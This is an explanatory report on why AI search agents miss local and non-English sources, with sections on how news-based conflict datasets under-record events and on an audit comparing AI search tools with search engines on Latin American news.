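# Geographic and linguistic blind spots in AI agents researching world events

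## How an AI agent finds its sources, and where local ones are lost

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and writes an answer from them, usually over several rounds. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all work as search agents when a question calls for current information. People use these agents to follow news in other countries, compare laws and policies, and watch for outbreaks or unrest. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey across 48 countries in which 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

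Much of what these users want to know about happens in small places. The fullest record of a flood or a new local rule may be a notice from a district office or a report in a provincial newspaper, often in a language other than English. An agent has a blind spot when it regularly misses such sources for some places or languages but finds them for others. Its answer may still read well and cite many sources, so the user has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

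### From question to citation

In a hypothetical case, a river embankment breaks in Kurigram, a district in northern Bangladesh, and the district administration closes forty schools. An analyst in London asks an AI agent, in English, which schools closed and for how long. The only complete answer is a notice in Bengali on the district administration's website. The analyst will see that notice cited only if five steps succeed: the agent writes a query that could match it, the search index contains the page, the ranking puts the page high enough for the agent to see it, the agent opens it and reaches the relevant passage, and the agent uses and cites it.

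An assistant may answer a question without searching the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A question about last week's flood would probably trigger a search on most assistants, so the five steps assume that a search happens.

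**Writing the query.** According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a similar technique called "query fan-out". A plainer term for a search that the system writes and sends itself while answering is "background query". In 171,264 conversations that 613 users donated, Amani and colleagues found an average of 1.8 queries per prompt on Claude and 4.6 on Grok, with the other two assistants in between. The queries were short, and the first ones took most of their words from the conversation so far.

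That habit matters for Kurigram because an English conversation supplies English words. The first queries will therefore probably be in English, although Amani and colleagues studied mainly English-language use and did not test this. Later queries take words from earlier results and become more specific about dates, places and names. An early result that names the flooded sub-district would help the agent a good deal, but if the early results are all in English, the words taken from them will be too. In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used questions that could not be answered using any single language, and traced 65.7% of the errors they could classify to agents that never reached all the languages they needed.

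A search engine can return only pages in its index, a stored copy of what its crawler has collected. Google's AI features link to a page only if it is indexed and eligible to appear with a text snippet, and Google advises site owners to allow crawling and to provide important content as text. OpenAI asks sites to admit its own crawler and to check that their hosting company lets it through. The Kurigram notice could fail on any of these counts, for instance if the office posted it as a scanned image or if a security setting on the government server blocks crawlers.

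Outsiders cannot inspect the large commercial indexes, but a public news archive gives some idea of how outlets go missing. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processes 1.36 billion articles that the non-profit Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026. Common Crawl's news crawler finds articles through machine-readable feeds and site maps, so it favours outlets that maintain them. A small paper with neither may report on a flood every day and still be missing from the archive. The archive's volume also drops from 2023, perhaps because many publishers began to block crawlers.

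A retriever ranks stored documents against a query, and there are two main kinds. A sparse retriever scores a document by the words it shares with the query. The standard one is BM25, which *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes as matching on term statistics. An English query about school closures has almost no text in common with a Bengali closure notice, except perhaps a number. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a list of numbers and ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's. If its training covered Bengali well, it can place an English question near a Bengali passage with the same meaning, but otherwise it places the passage arbitrarily.

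Agents see so few search results that they are likely to miss a low-ranked page. Amani and colleagues counted about 5 results per query on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT. Well-known sites take up part of that short list. The ten most frequent domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. The most common sites also differ by product. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared on Claude, so a local source that one assistant misses may turn up on another.

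An agent may not receive the relevant part of a page even when the page ranks well in search. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "evidence-delivery gap" for the difference between the passages a search pipeline has available and those the agent receives. One cause is document length. Chen and colleagues showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each document (a token is a word or part of one). For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appeared within that limit in at least one of the documents containing it. For the other 13.5%, it appeared only further down, where a notice might well put its list of schools.

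**Using and citing.** Agents don't cite most of the search results they retrieve. In the donated conversations, the share of results cited ranged from 1.8% on Grok to 34.1% on DeepSeek, and the cited pages came from more popular sites than the results as a whole. Depending on the assistant and the setting, 14% to 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on results that the answer did not cite. The Kurigram notice could therefore shape the answer without being cited, and the analyst would get the right list of schools with no way to check it.

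AI search may not always favour famous sites. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search tools with Google and Bing on about 56,000 queries, most of them built from trending topics in the United States. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, against 10.3 for the search engines, but favoured less popular sites. This is compatible with Amani and colleagues' findings because they compared cited pages with the other pages the same assistant had retrieved, while Zhang and colleagues compared them with the first page of results from an ordinary search engine. Neither comparison shows whether the less popular sites were local to the events in question.

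### A worked example

Invented probabilities for the Kurigram notice make it easier to see how the losses combine. Each figure assumes that the step before it succeeded.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The agent writes a search that could match the notice | 0.6 | 60% |
| Index | The search engine holds the page | 0.7 | 42% |
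| Ranking | The page appears among the results the agent sees | 0.5 | 21% |
| Opening | The agent opens the page and reaches the passage | 0.8 | 17% |
| Citation | The agent uses the notice and cites it | 0.7 | 12% |

No single step looks disastrous, yet the notice reaches the answer only about 12% of the time. If an engineer makes the query step certain by forcing the agent to search in Bengali, the chance of a citation rises to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 20%. Perfecting any one step divides the final probability by that step's old probability, so the weakest step offers the largest gain. Here that is ranking, and perfecting it alone would give about 24%. Perfecting both the query and the ranking would give 39%.

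Because these chances multiply, a small disadvantage at each step becomes a large one overall. A source with a 90% chance of passing each of the five steps is cited 59% of the time, and one with an 80% chance is cited 33% of the time.

Real agents search more than once, which helps up to a point. If the index either holds the notice or does not, and the other four steps start over on each attempt, five attempts would raise the chance of a citation from 12% to about 42%. More attempts could never raise it above 70%, because the index lacks the notice in the other 30% of cases. The 42% figure is probably too high, since an agent that wrote a poor query once is likely to write a similar one next time.

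### Four kinds of source

A source can have any one of four properties without the others, though discussions of this problem often conflate them. A domestic outlet is a news outlet based in the country where the event happened, whatever language it publishes in. A local-language source uses a language of the place where the event happened. A sub-national source comes from a state, province, district or town, and may be official or journalistic. A primary source is a document or first-hand report from those who acted or were present, such as a decree or a health bulletin.

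| Source (hypothetical) | Domestic outlet | Local-language | Sub-national | Primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language national daily in Dhaka, on the flood | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Bengali service of a foreign broadcaster, on the flood | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Bengali weekly in Kurigram, on the flood | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its reporter was there |
| District administration's notice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
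| An English town council's web page, on its own road closure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The problem also exists in English-speaking countries, where an agent that reads English perfectly could still miss the town council's page. An agent that cites the Dhaka daily has found a domestic outlet but may still have missed everything written in Kurigram.

A country's domestic outlets may not publish in a local language, and text in a local language may not be independent of the government. Tagalog makes up only 0.010% of the pages in Common Crawl's general web archive, which *M-GATE* (2026) attributes to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. A search for Tagalog text would therefore return quite different results from a search for Philippine outlets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in a large multilingual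 collection of web text came from state media, so an agent that searches in Turkmen may retrieve the government's account of events.

Domestic sources are also hard to identify. Kerche and colleagues assign each website to a country by its address ending (.br for Brazil, for example), then by where its owner registered it, then by where its visitors are, and they check the 500 most frequent news sites by hand. Lazzaroni and colleagues combine five kinds of evidence and still cannot place 41.9% of their domains, mostly sites with general endings such as .com. When they tested the method on 225 sites, 88.8% of the countries it assigned were right. The sites that are hard to place are probably the obscure ones, which makes small local outlets difficult to count.

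### How much of the web is in which language

English is by far the most common language on the web, though its exact share depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives these shares of websites for 15 August 2026: English 49.5%, Spanish 6.0%, German 5.9%, Japanese 4.9%, French 4.5%, Portuguese 4.1%, Chinese 1.3% and Arabic 0.6%. Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers, accounts for 0.1%.

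English has a smaller share of web pages than of websites. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, report that in July 2026 English accounted for 49.6% of websites in the W3Techs survey but 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl's archive. They warn that neither figure counts words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 25.0% of pages in the August 2026 archive combined English with another language, while 35.9% were in English only and 37.3% had no English. English therefore makes up roughly a third to a half of the web, and most of the world's languages together account for very little of the rest.

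In the news archive that Lazzaroni and colleagues processed, coverage drops even more sharply for the least-represented languages. The archive holds about 507 million articles in English and about 41,500 in Yoruba, a language of tens of millions of people in West Africa, or roughly 12,000 English articles for each Yoruba one. These counts are uncertain because language-detection programs can disagree. For Eastern Mari, a language of Russia's Volga region, one program found 6,612 articles in the archive and another found 66,556.

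Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text for training models and search systems. A search agent working in such a language has fewer pages to find, and its retriever has had less training in ranking them. But search software can also handle a language poorly when it has plenty of web pages. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that Persian has huge collections of raw text, including one of 72.9 billion tokens, but still lacks good labelled data for many specialist tasks.

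### What "systematic" has to mean

One missed notice from Kurigram doesn't show that agents systematically miss sources from Bangladesh or in Bengali. To show that, a test must find that the loss varies with place or language among comparable events, because otherwise a gap might only reflect that one flood was bigger news than another. The test also needs a list of sources known to exist, so that researchers can distinguish sources the agent missed from sources that never existed.

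Given such a list, the natural measure is evidence recall, the share of the documents known to be needed that the agent's searches returned. If an answer needs six documents and the searches return three, recall is 50%. A test might compare a hundred floods in Bangladesh with a hundred of similar size in Britain, each with its list of official notices and local reports. Recall of 20% for the first group and 60% for the second would be a systematic loss, and further tests would have to separate the effect of the country from that of the language. If recall were 20% for both, the agent would be bad at finding local sources in both countries, which is also a serious fault but needs a different fix.

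Existing studies each meet part of this standard. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark because live web search makes it unclear which component failed. It has 830 questions, a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and an average of six documents per question that people have confirmed as evidence. With everything else fixed, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a recall of 61.7% using BM25 and 79.0% using a strong dense retriever. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses translation to spread that evidence over twelve languages, four of them low-resource African ones. In one version of the test, all the evidence for a question is in a single assigned language, and in the other, each document's language is chosen at random. The questions and the content of the evidence stay the same, so a drop in recall points to language rather than harder questions. But because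 every page is already in the collection, the test cannot detect sources lost at the indexing stage.

Kerche and colleagues, by contrast, study real events and live products, and they vary the language of the question separately from the location of the user. They measure the share of domestic outlets among the sources returned. A low share could mean that the system passed over local reports or that local outlets had published few, and the researchers call for work on where in the pipeline the concentration arises.

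Compiling the list of pages an agent should find is the hard part. Chen and colleagues started from pages that OpenAI's o3 model had found, which people then checked and supplemented. They dropped questions whose evidence they could not complete, and 830 of the original 1,266 remained. If neither the model nor the checkers could find a page, it is not on the list, so no agent loses marks for missing it. For Kurigram, someone who reads Bengali and knows which offices and newspapers to check would have to compile a trustworthy list before any agent runs a search.

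## Conflict reporting: what the news record omits before any AI reads it

Researchers can often check news coverage of wars and protests against the logs of violent events that armies, police forces and UN missions keep. Social scientists were making such comparisons long before anyone used AI agents to follow conflicts. The results give an idea of how much an agent searching the news will miss because nobody reported it.

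Most of this work concerns conflict event datasets, which list individual battles, attacks and protests with a date and a place. Three are widely used. Software compiles GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), while people compile ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) and the event dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP).

### How a news report becomes an event

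GDELT's software extracts who did what to whom from incoming articles, codes each action from a standard list and publishes new records every 15 minutes. One article can produce several records, one for each pair of actors and each type of event. Updates and reprints add more. In 2014 the statistics site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart a steep rise in kidnappings in Nigeria, then had to apologise. Much of the rise came from repeated coverage of a single event, the mass kidnapping of schoolgirls in Chibok.

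The coding software works mainly on English text, so articles in other languages are first machine-translated. The GDELT Project's *GDELT Translingual* lists 65 supported languages, which made up 98.4% of the non-English news the project monitored each day. That percentage excludes outlets GDELT does not monitor. The list includes Bengali, Nepali and Somali but omits Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Hausa and Pashto. The best translation models covered only six European languages, and when a lot of news arrived at once, the system lowered translation quality to finish within 15 minutes. The GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0 Now Online* announces a later version that handles 109 languages and dialects, with GDELT's datasets due to move to it one by one.

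ACLED relies on people who know each country. According to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023), its researchers go through thousands of sources every week and build a separate source list for each country. The lists include local newspapers, reports by aid and human rights groups, vetted social media accounts and local organisations that monitor violence. The sources are in over 75 languages, according to ACLED's codebook. ACLED labels each event by how close its source was, on a seven-step scale from local partner to international outlet. A newspaper in São Paulo counts as sub-national when it reports on São Paulo and as international when it reports on China.

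UCDP also uses human coders, but they start largely from English-language newswires, and the rules for inclusion are stricter. An event must have killed at least one person, and the conflict it belongs to must have killed at least 25 in a year. Once a conflict qualifies, UCDP also includes its events from quieter years. ACLED has no minimum death count and also records protests and riots. The two datasets can therefore differ greatly even when the news is the same. For the Philippines in 2020, ACLED recorded 1,287 events of political violence and UCDP 157, mainly because most killings in the government's drug war fell outside UCDP's definitions.

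### Checking the news against military records

The best-known test of news-based conflict data is *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2015), which checked which insurgent attacks in a military dataset from Afghanistan had appeared in the international news. The dataset was a log of the attacks US and Coalition forces knew of, and it contained almost all insurgent attacks. International media were more likely to report an attack if the area had mobile phone coverage, presumably because witnesses there could reach journalists. A researcher with only the news-based data would have concluded that phones increase insurgent violence, but the effect disappeared in the military data.

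Weidmann then looked at Africa, where Pierskalla and Hollenbach had argued in 2013 that phones increase violence. No military log was available, so he tested whether the apparent effect of phones shrank as the death toll rose. Reporting bias should shrink in this way, because an attack that kills twenty people will make the news with or without a phone signal. The apparent effect did shrink in the African data, so reporting bias probably produced much of it.

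Hollenbach and Pierskalla disagreed. Their reply found that the effect of phones on violence was stable across levels of severity and held in a simulation in which up to 25% of events in unconnected areas were missing, according to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026). Whether phones increase violence in Africa therefore remains in dispute, but the Afghan finding about which attacks make the international news does not depend on the answer.

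Events that make the news may still be recorded with the wrong details. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, Weidmann describes matching 1,077 deadly clashes from 2008 and 2009 in the military log with their news-based records. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the true one, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas. The casualty figures agreed in about half of the cases, and the news-based figures were not generally too high or too low. An analyst could therefore put some trust in news-based casualty totals for the whole war but should be wary of claims about a particular village.

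The Afghanistan comparison covers only one war, and military logs have gaps of their own. Shaver's *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* extended the comparison to official records from Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The project also repeated published studies that had used high-quality official data, this time with news-based data, and could not reproduce most of the original results.

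### Why events go unreported

Distance affects which events newspapers cover, even in a rich country with a free press. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, gathered the riots and other disorders that newspapers across the United States recorded in 1968 and 1969. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together covered fewer than half. Whether they covered a disorder depended on its intensity, how far away it was and the size of the city. In a war zone, reporters trying to reach distant events also face bad roads, no phone signal and the risk of being shot.

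Foreign editors also prefer stories in which people died, often in large numbers. Journalists who had worked for major outlets described this preference in interviews for *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, by Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues. One said that attacks killing six or ten soldiers in Burkina Faso no longer made international headlines because they happened too often. Others said a protest typically needed thousands of participants before they would write about it.

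The news record is less reliable for violence without deaths. Croicu and Eck (2022), in *Reporting of Non-Fatal Conflict Events*, compared news reports of abductions during Nepal's civil war with a fuller record. The reports roughly matched the overall pattern but matched poorly for smaller areas and shorter periods. They also compared a news-based dataset with direct observations of troop movements in Darfur and found no events in common.

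News agencies sometimes cover an event without publishing an article. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues followed the Associated Press's coverage plans for a month in 2023 and identified 65 relevant events, mostly protests and similar events. The agency planned written stories for 38 of them and only photos or video for 25. A search agent that reads text would find little more than a caption for each of those 25.

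Censorship both delays reports and prevents them. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the dataset held 445 events at the end of that month and 870 by late December. Events with more deaths entered sooner, as did events in democracies and in countries with less government censorship. But events also tended to appear sooner where media self-censorship was stronger. The researchers suggest that journalists in such places may drop sensitive stories altogether instead of reporting them late, which would lower the average delay. If so, a record that fills up quickly may be missing more events.

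Journalists in dangerous places face several of these obstacles at once. A reporter who worked with Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues in Pakistan blamed the thin coverage of Balochistan province on lawlessness, remoteness, poor communications and strict army control.

A country's political system also affects what its newspapers print about a foreign war. In *Filtering revolution*, Baum and Zhukov (2015) compared events in the 2011 Libyan uprising with coverage in newspapers from 113 countries. Newspapers in non-democracies under-reported protests against the government, largely ignored government atrocities and over-reported rebel atrocities. Newspapers in democracies showed the opposite pattern. Military alliances don't seem to explain this, because newspapers in democracies that took part in the war covered it much like those in democracies that stayed out. Adding more newspapers from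 democracies would therefore have repeated the same slant.

The number of outlets can also exaggerate how many independent accounts exist. The automated datasets and commercial news archives such as Factiva rely heavily on a few international agencies, as Demarest and Langer (2019) point out in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*. Ownership adds to the repetition. Baum and Zhukov (2018), in *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict*, studied 591,532 articles from 2,505 newspapers and found that newspapers with the same owner covered wars more similarly. An agent that cites ten articles about an attack may be citing ten versions of one agency's report.

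In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) roughly measured how uneven conflict coverage is by dividing the number of conflict-related articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED for each of 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event, South Sudan 1.02, Ukraine 4.21 and Israel 63.9, about 220 times Myanmar's figure.

Part of that gap comes from how the datasets are compiled. GDELT's original language list left out Burmese, which would reduce the article count for Myanmar, while ACLED uses local partners there, which raises the event count. Nemkova treats GDELT as a measure of mainly English-language news. The ratio is therefore a better guide to what someone searching in English is likely to find than to how much people in Myanmar have written about their own war, which it measures poorly.

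### How much local sources add

Demarest and Langer review studies from several countries in which sources closer to events recorded more of them. In Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay, national newspapers reported substantially more protests than international ones. In Nigeria, datasets built from international sources under-represented conflict events, especially protests. In Indonesia, district newspapers recorded more violent incidents than provincial ones. The Nigerian study and a similar one in Pakistan also found that the missing events were unevenly spread within each country, so an analyst could get the national trend roughly right and still misjudge where conflict was worst.

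Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues measured how much extra sources add to the record of attacks outside regular military operations in Israel and the Palestinian territories between 2000 and early 2023. Three established datasets, one of them ACLED, held 4,516 such attacks. The researchers found another 4,191 in a Hebrew-language news site, government lists and catalogues by organisations sympathetic to one side or the other. The established datasets had 72% of all the fatal attacks identified but only 50% of the non-fatal ones, and they included almost every shooting but almost no stone-throwing. They were also more complete for attacks by Palestinians than for attacks by Israelis, so the missing events would have changed an analyst's view of who was attacking whom.

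The same team then paid seven freelance journalists in five countries to log every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not an editor would want it. The team compared the logs with ACLED's entries for the same periods. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about which incidents matched.

| Country | Journalists | Incidents logged | New to ACLED | Already in ACLED for the period | Increase |
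|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 2 | 31 | 18–20 | 24 | 75–83% |
| Mozambique | 1 | 18 | 4–9 | 30 | 13–30% |
| Pakistan | 2 | 184 | 113–140 | 587 | 19–24% |
| Peru | 1 | 34 | 19–21 | 169 | 11–12% |
| South Africa | 1 | 19 | 7–10 | 194 | 4–5% |

These increases are on top of ACLED's existing local sources, which already supply much of its data. In Somalia, 69% of its events come only from a local source network. One or two extra reporters made a large difference in Zimbabwe and a small one in South Africa. In a month, the reporters in Pakistan logged between 59 and 83 deaths that ACLED did not have, and many of the newly found attacks were in Balochistan. ACLED had missed more than half of what the journalists logged in Pakistan, Peru and Zimbabwe, though the samples are small and seven freelancers can't represent all local reporting.

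UN figures from South Sudan suggest that gaps can even reverse a trend. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues compared civilian deaths recorded by the UN peacekeeping mission with those in the two human-coded datasets. For 2020, ACLED's count was 27% of the UN's, and UCDP's was about 4%. The team's percentages imply that the UN count rose from about 1,130 in 2019 to 2,430 in 2020, while ACLED's fell from about 970 to 660. Someone watching only ACLED would have thought civilians were getting safer. Some of the UN's rise may reflect better monitoring by the mission, but that would not explain why ACLED's count fell.

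### Local sources have biases too

Local outlets have biases of their own, which could replace those of international news. Oliver and Myers, in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, checked local newspapers in a small US city against a year of police records. The newspapers had covered 32% of 382 public events, favouring those that were large, central, contentious or sponsored by business groups. If local papers in a peaceful American city miss two thirds of public events, a district weekly in a war zone could easily miss more. Demarest and Langer add that local papers may answer to an owner or to the state, and that little systematic research has tested how this affects conflict data.

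Other local sources have different gaps. Razakason and colleagues describe a study of state violence in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995 in which newspapers, human rights organisations and interviews with witnesses each gave a different account. The newspapers focused on cities and under-reported rural violence. The human rights organisations emphasised killings with many victims. The interviews gave a mainly rural account from the victims' side.

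ACLED holds that more sources do not automatically make data more reliable, since a poorly chosen addition can amplify an existing bias. Its researchers therefore look for combinations in which one source covers what another misses. They use some reports by armed groups, which exaggerate their successes but may be the only regular source from the areas they control. If a group claims a large attack, researchers look for confirmation elsewhere, because other sources should have noticed it. They can't check small clashes in remote areas this way. Local sources are most useful for those clashes, so adding local sources will bring in some false reports along with the true ones.

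Local sources do need checking, but that doesn't justify leaving them out. An international agency and a district newspaper tend to miss different things, so using both should leave fewer gaps than using either alone. Combining them helps less when the same obstacle stops everyone. If an army closes a province to all reporters, for example, local and foreign outlets will probably miss the same events.

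### Testing an agent against an incomplete record

These gaps complicate measuring recall, which requires a list of what an agent should have found. Suppose that 100 attacks happen in each of two provinces, and that the international news reports 90 in the first and 40 in the second. If an agent finds 80% of the reported attacks in each province, its recall measured against the international news is the same in both, and it appears to treat them equally. But it has found 72 of the 100 attacks in the first province and only 32 of the 100 in the second.

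Such a test can also penalise a better agent. If an agent searches local newspapers and finds ten more attacks in the second province, none of them will be on the reference list. Depending on the scoring, the extra attacks will be ignored or counted as errors. Tests built on event datasets have a similar problem. Kerche and colleagues, for example, took the events for their Latin American audit from GDELT, so the audit could not include events that GDELT missed.

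A better test would draw its events from records made independently of the news, such as military logs, UN casualty files or the notes of hired reporters. Someone who reads the local languages would then search for published accounts of each event and sort the events by whether they had international coverage, only local coverage or none. If an agent finds the internationally covered events but misses the locally covered ones, the fault lies with the agent or its search engine. If nobody published anything, the agent isn't at fault for finding nothing, but it should say that it found no reports, not conclude that the area was calm.

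The date of the test also affects an agent's score. In the week that Razakason and colleagues use as their example, ACLED at first listed only about half of the events it would eventually include. An agent tested against that version in late June could have missed most of the other 425 events without lowering its score.

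## News about nine Latin American countries: AI search compared with search engines

Kerche and colleagues put the same questions about Latin American news to language models and search engines. People in the region who searched in their own language got a smaller share of domestic news from every model than from the average search engine. Results for other users were mixed.

### How the audit worked

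The events date from 29 April to 29 May 2025. The researchers chose that month because it fell after the models' training data ended, so the models would probably have to search. They took the nine Latin American countries with the most mentions in GDELT, which were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. From each one they picked the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned events, ignoring any with fewer than five mentions. One researcher then reviewed the 3,600 headlines and dropped events that had little to do with the country, which left 1,901.

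GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each headline into a casual question and translated the question into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish for the other seven countries. A researcher who knows all four languages checked samples and found that 93% of 200 questions made sense without the headline and 97% of 100 translations were accurate. The audit doesn't cover Haitian Creole, the main language of most Haitians.

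The researchers sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four language models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, xAI's Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. They combined two languages with two locations to represent four types of user.

| User type | Location | Language of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Country of the event | Local language |
| Tourist | Country of the event | English |
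| Diaspora | United States | Local language |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

Local and tourist users differ only in language, while local and diaspora users differ only in location. Testing 1,901 events with seven systems and four user types would require 53,228 requests. The actual total was 49,207, partly because Claude could not search from four of the countries and Bing results were unavailable for Brazil.

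The researchers kept the first ten results from each search engine. They also kept every page the models retrieved, except with GPT-4o mini, which shows only the pages it cites. They then analysed only the news sites.

### Two measures

The effective number of news outlets shows how much a system relies on the same outlets from one answer to the next. Take two answers at random and pick one outlet at random from each. The chance that the two picks match is the collision probability:

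C = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

Here n is the number of answers with at least one news outlet, Sᵢ is the set of outlets in answer i, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. The effective number is N = 1/C.

Suppose three answers cite the outlets {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. The two identical answers share both outlets, so if we pick one outlet at random from each, the picks match with probability 2/(2 × 2), or 1/2. Each of the other two pairs shares only A, so the probability is 1/4. The average over the three pairs is 1/3, so N is 3. The answers overlap as much as if the system had drawn its outlets evenly from a pool of three.

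The share of domestic outlets is simpler. For each answer, divide the number of outlets based in the country of the event by the number of all news outlets, then average over the answers:

D = (1/n) × Σ |Sᵢ(domestic)| / |Sᵢ|

If one answer has one domestic outlet out of two and another has three out of ten, their shares are 50% and 30%, and their average, D, is 40%. Pooling all twelve outlets would give 33%, because the answer with more outlets would count for more.

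A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited the same five Brazilian newspapers for every event in Brazil, its domestic share would be 100% but its effective number would be only 5. Neither measure counts answers that cite no news outlet, so a model that answers only from other kinds of source doesn't lower its scores.

### Diversity fell most clearly in English

This table gives the effective number of outlets for questions about events in the same country.

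| System | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 17 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 31 | 40 | 33 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Google | 24 | 31 | 65 | 80 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 40 | 79 | 83 |
| Bing | 54 | 49 | 78 | 87 |

In English, every model drew on fewer effective outlets than every search engine. Most of that gap arises because the search engines' average roughly doubled, from 41 for local users to 83 for foreigners, while GPT-4o mini, Claude and Grok changed much less. An English search can probably return outlets from many countries, including some with little connection to the event, so a high number doesn't mean the coverage is local.

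The findings for local languages were less clear. Grok and Claude gave more diverse results than Google for local users, and Grok also did so for the diaspora. But neither model's results were clearly more diverse than those of Bing or Yahoo. GPT-4o mini and Perplexity gave less diverse results than all three search engines.

Kerche and colleagues also calculated the measure across all nine countries together. If a system used different outlets for each country, the combined number should be much higher than the number for a single country. Grok's number rose from 42 to 148 for local users but only from 45 to 67 for foreigners, which suggests that it often used the same outlets for foreigners whichever country they asked about. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini's number for foreigners rose only from 12 to 14, so it seems to have relied on much the same small group of outlets for Peru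 as for Haiti.

### Local users lost domestic news

For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that the average search engine returned were domestic. The next table shows how many percentage points each model was above or below the average search engine. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
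| GPT-4o mini | −3.6* | +1.5 | +5.9* | +3.4* |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5* | +2.1* | −7.6* | −2.3* |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6* | −1.5* | −3.7* | +1.8* |

A local user who switched from the average search engine to Perplexity would have seen the share of domestic news fall from about 41% to about 30%. For the other users, whether AI search gave more or less domestic news than the search engines depended on the model. Grok gave tourists much less but the diaspora slightly more, while GPT-4o mini gave tourists and foreigners more.

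The size of the loss also depends on which search engine people used before. Google returned the smallest domestic share of the three search engines for every type of user. Compared with Google alone, GPT-4o mini's shortfall for local users was no longer statistically significant, though the other three models still returned a smaller domestic share.

Only Brazil and Argentina had domestic shares above 50% on every system. Shares were generally higher in countries with more websites registered under the national address ending, such as .br. Using those endings to assign sites to countries could explain part of this pattern, but probably not much of it, because the researchers checked by hand the sites that supplied 84.3% of the news sources.

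In Peru, Google's domestic share differed from that of the other search engines by more than 20 points, which is larger than any average gap between the models and the search engines. GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than Google in Peru and El Salvador.

### Some events were not very local

Some events in the sample took place mainly outside the country they are filed under. One question filed under Mexico is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, a group of towns in Iowa and Illinois. Two filed under Venezuela are about US court cases concerning Venezuelan migrants. One of these is whether the Associated Press is covering the ruling, and a good answer to it would have to cite an American source.

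AI search can cite foreign sources even for events that closely involve a Latin American country. Kerche and colleagues print part of Grok's answer to a question about who had pressed Venezuela to release a US Air Force veteran, according to his family. Of the first six sources, five are American outlets and one is Indian. American newspapers are an obvious place to look for what an American family said, so the lack of a Venezuelan source among them does not show that Grok searched badly.

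Events like these lower the domestic share on every system, so the 41.3% figure is a poor measure of how often search engines find local news about local events. The researchers cite an earlier count of sources on Google News's main pages, in which 88.9% were domestic in Brazil, 78.3% in Mexico and 63% in Colombia. The gaps between models and search engines are more reliable than the percentages because every system received largely the same questions.

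An Australian study shows how much the choice of questions matters. The University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026) describes 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. Only about a fifth of them linked to Australian media. But the seven prompts had a global focus, and one asked for the day's top global stories, so a low Australian share is unsurprising. The research dates from 2024, according to *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026).

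### Limits of the models and measures

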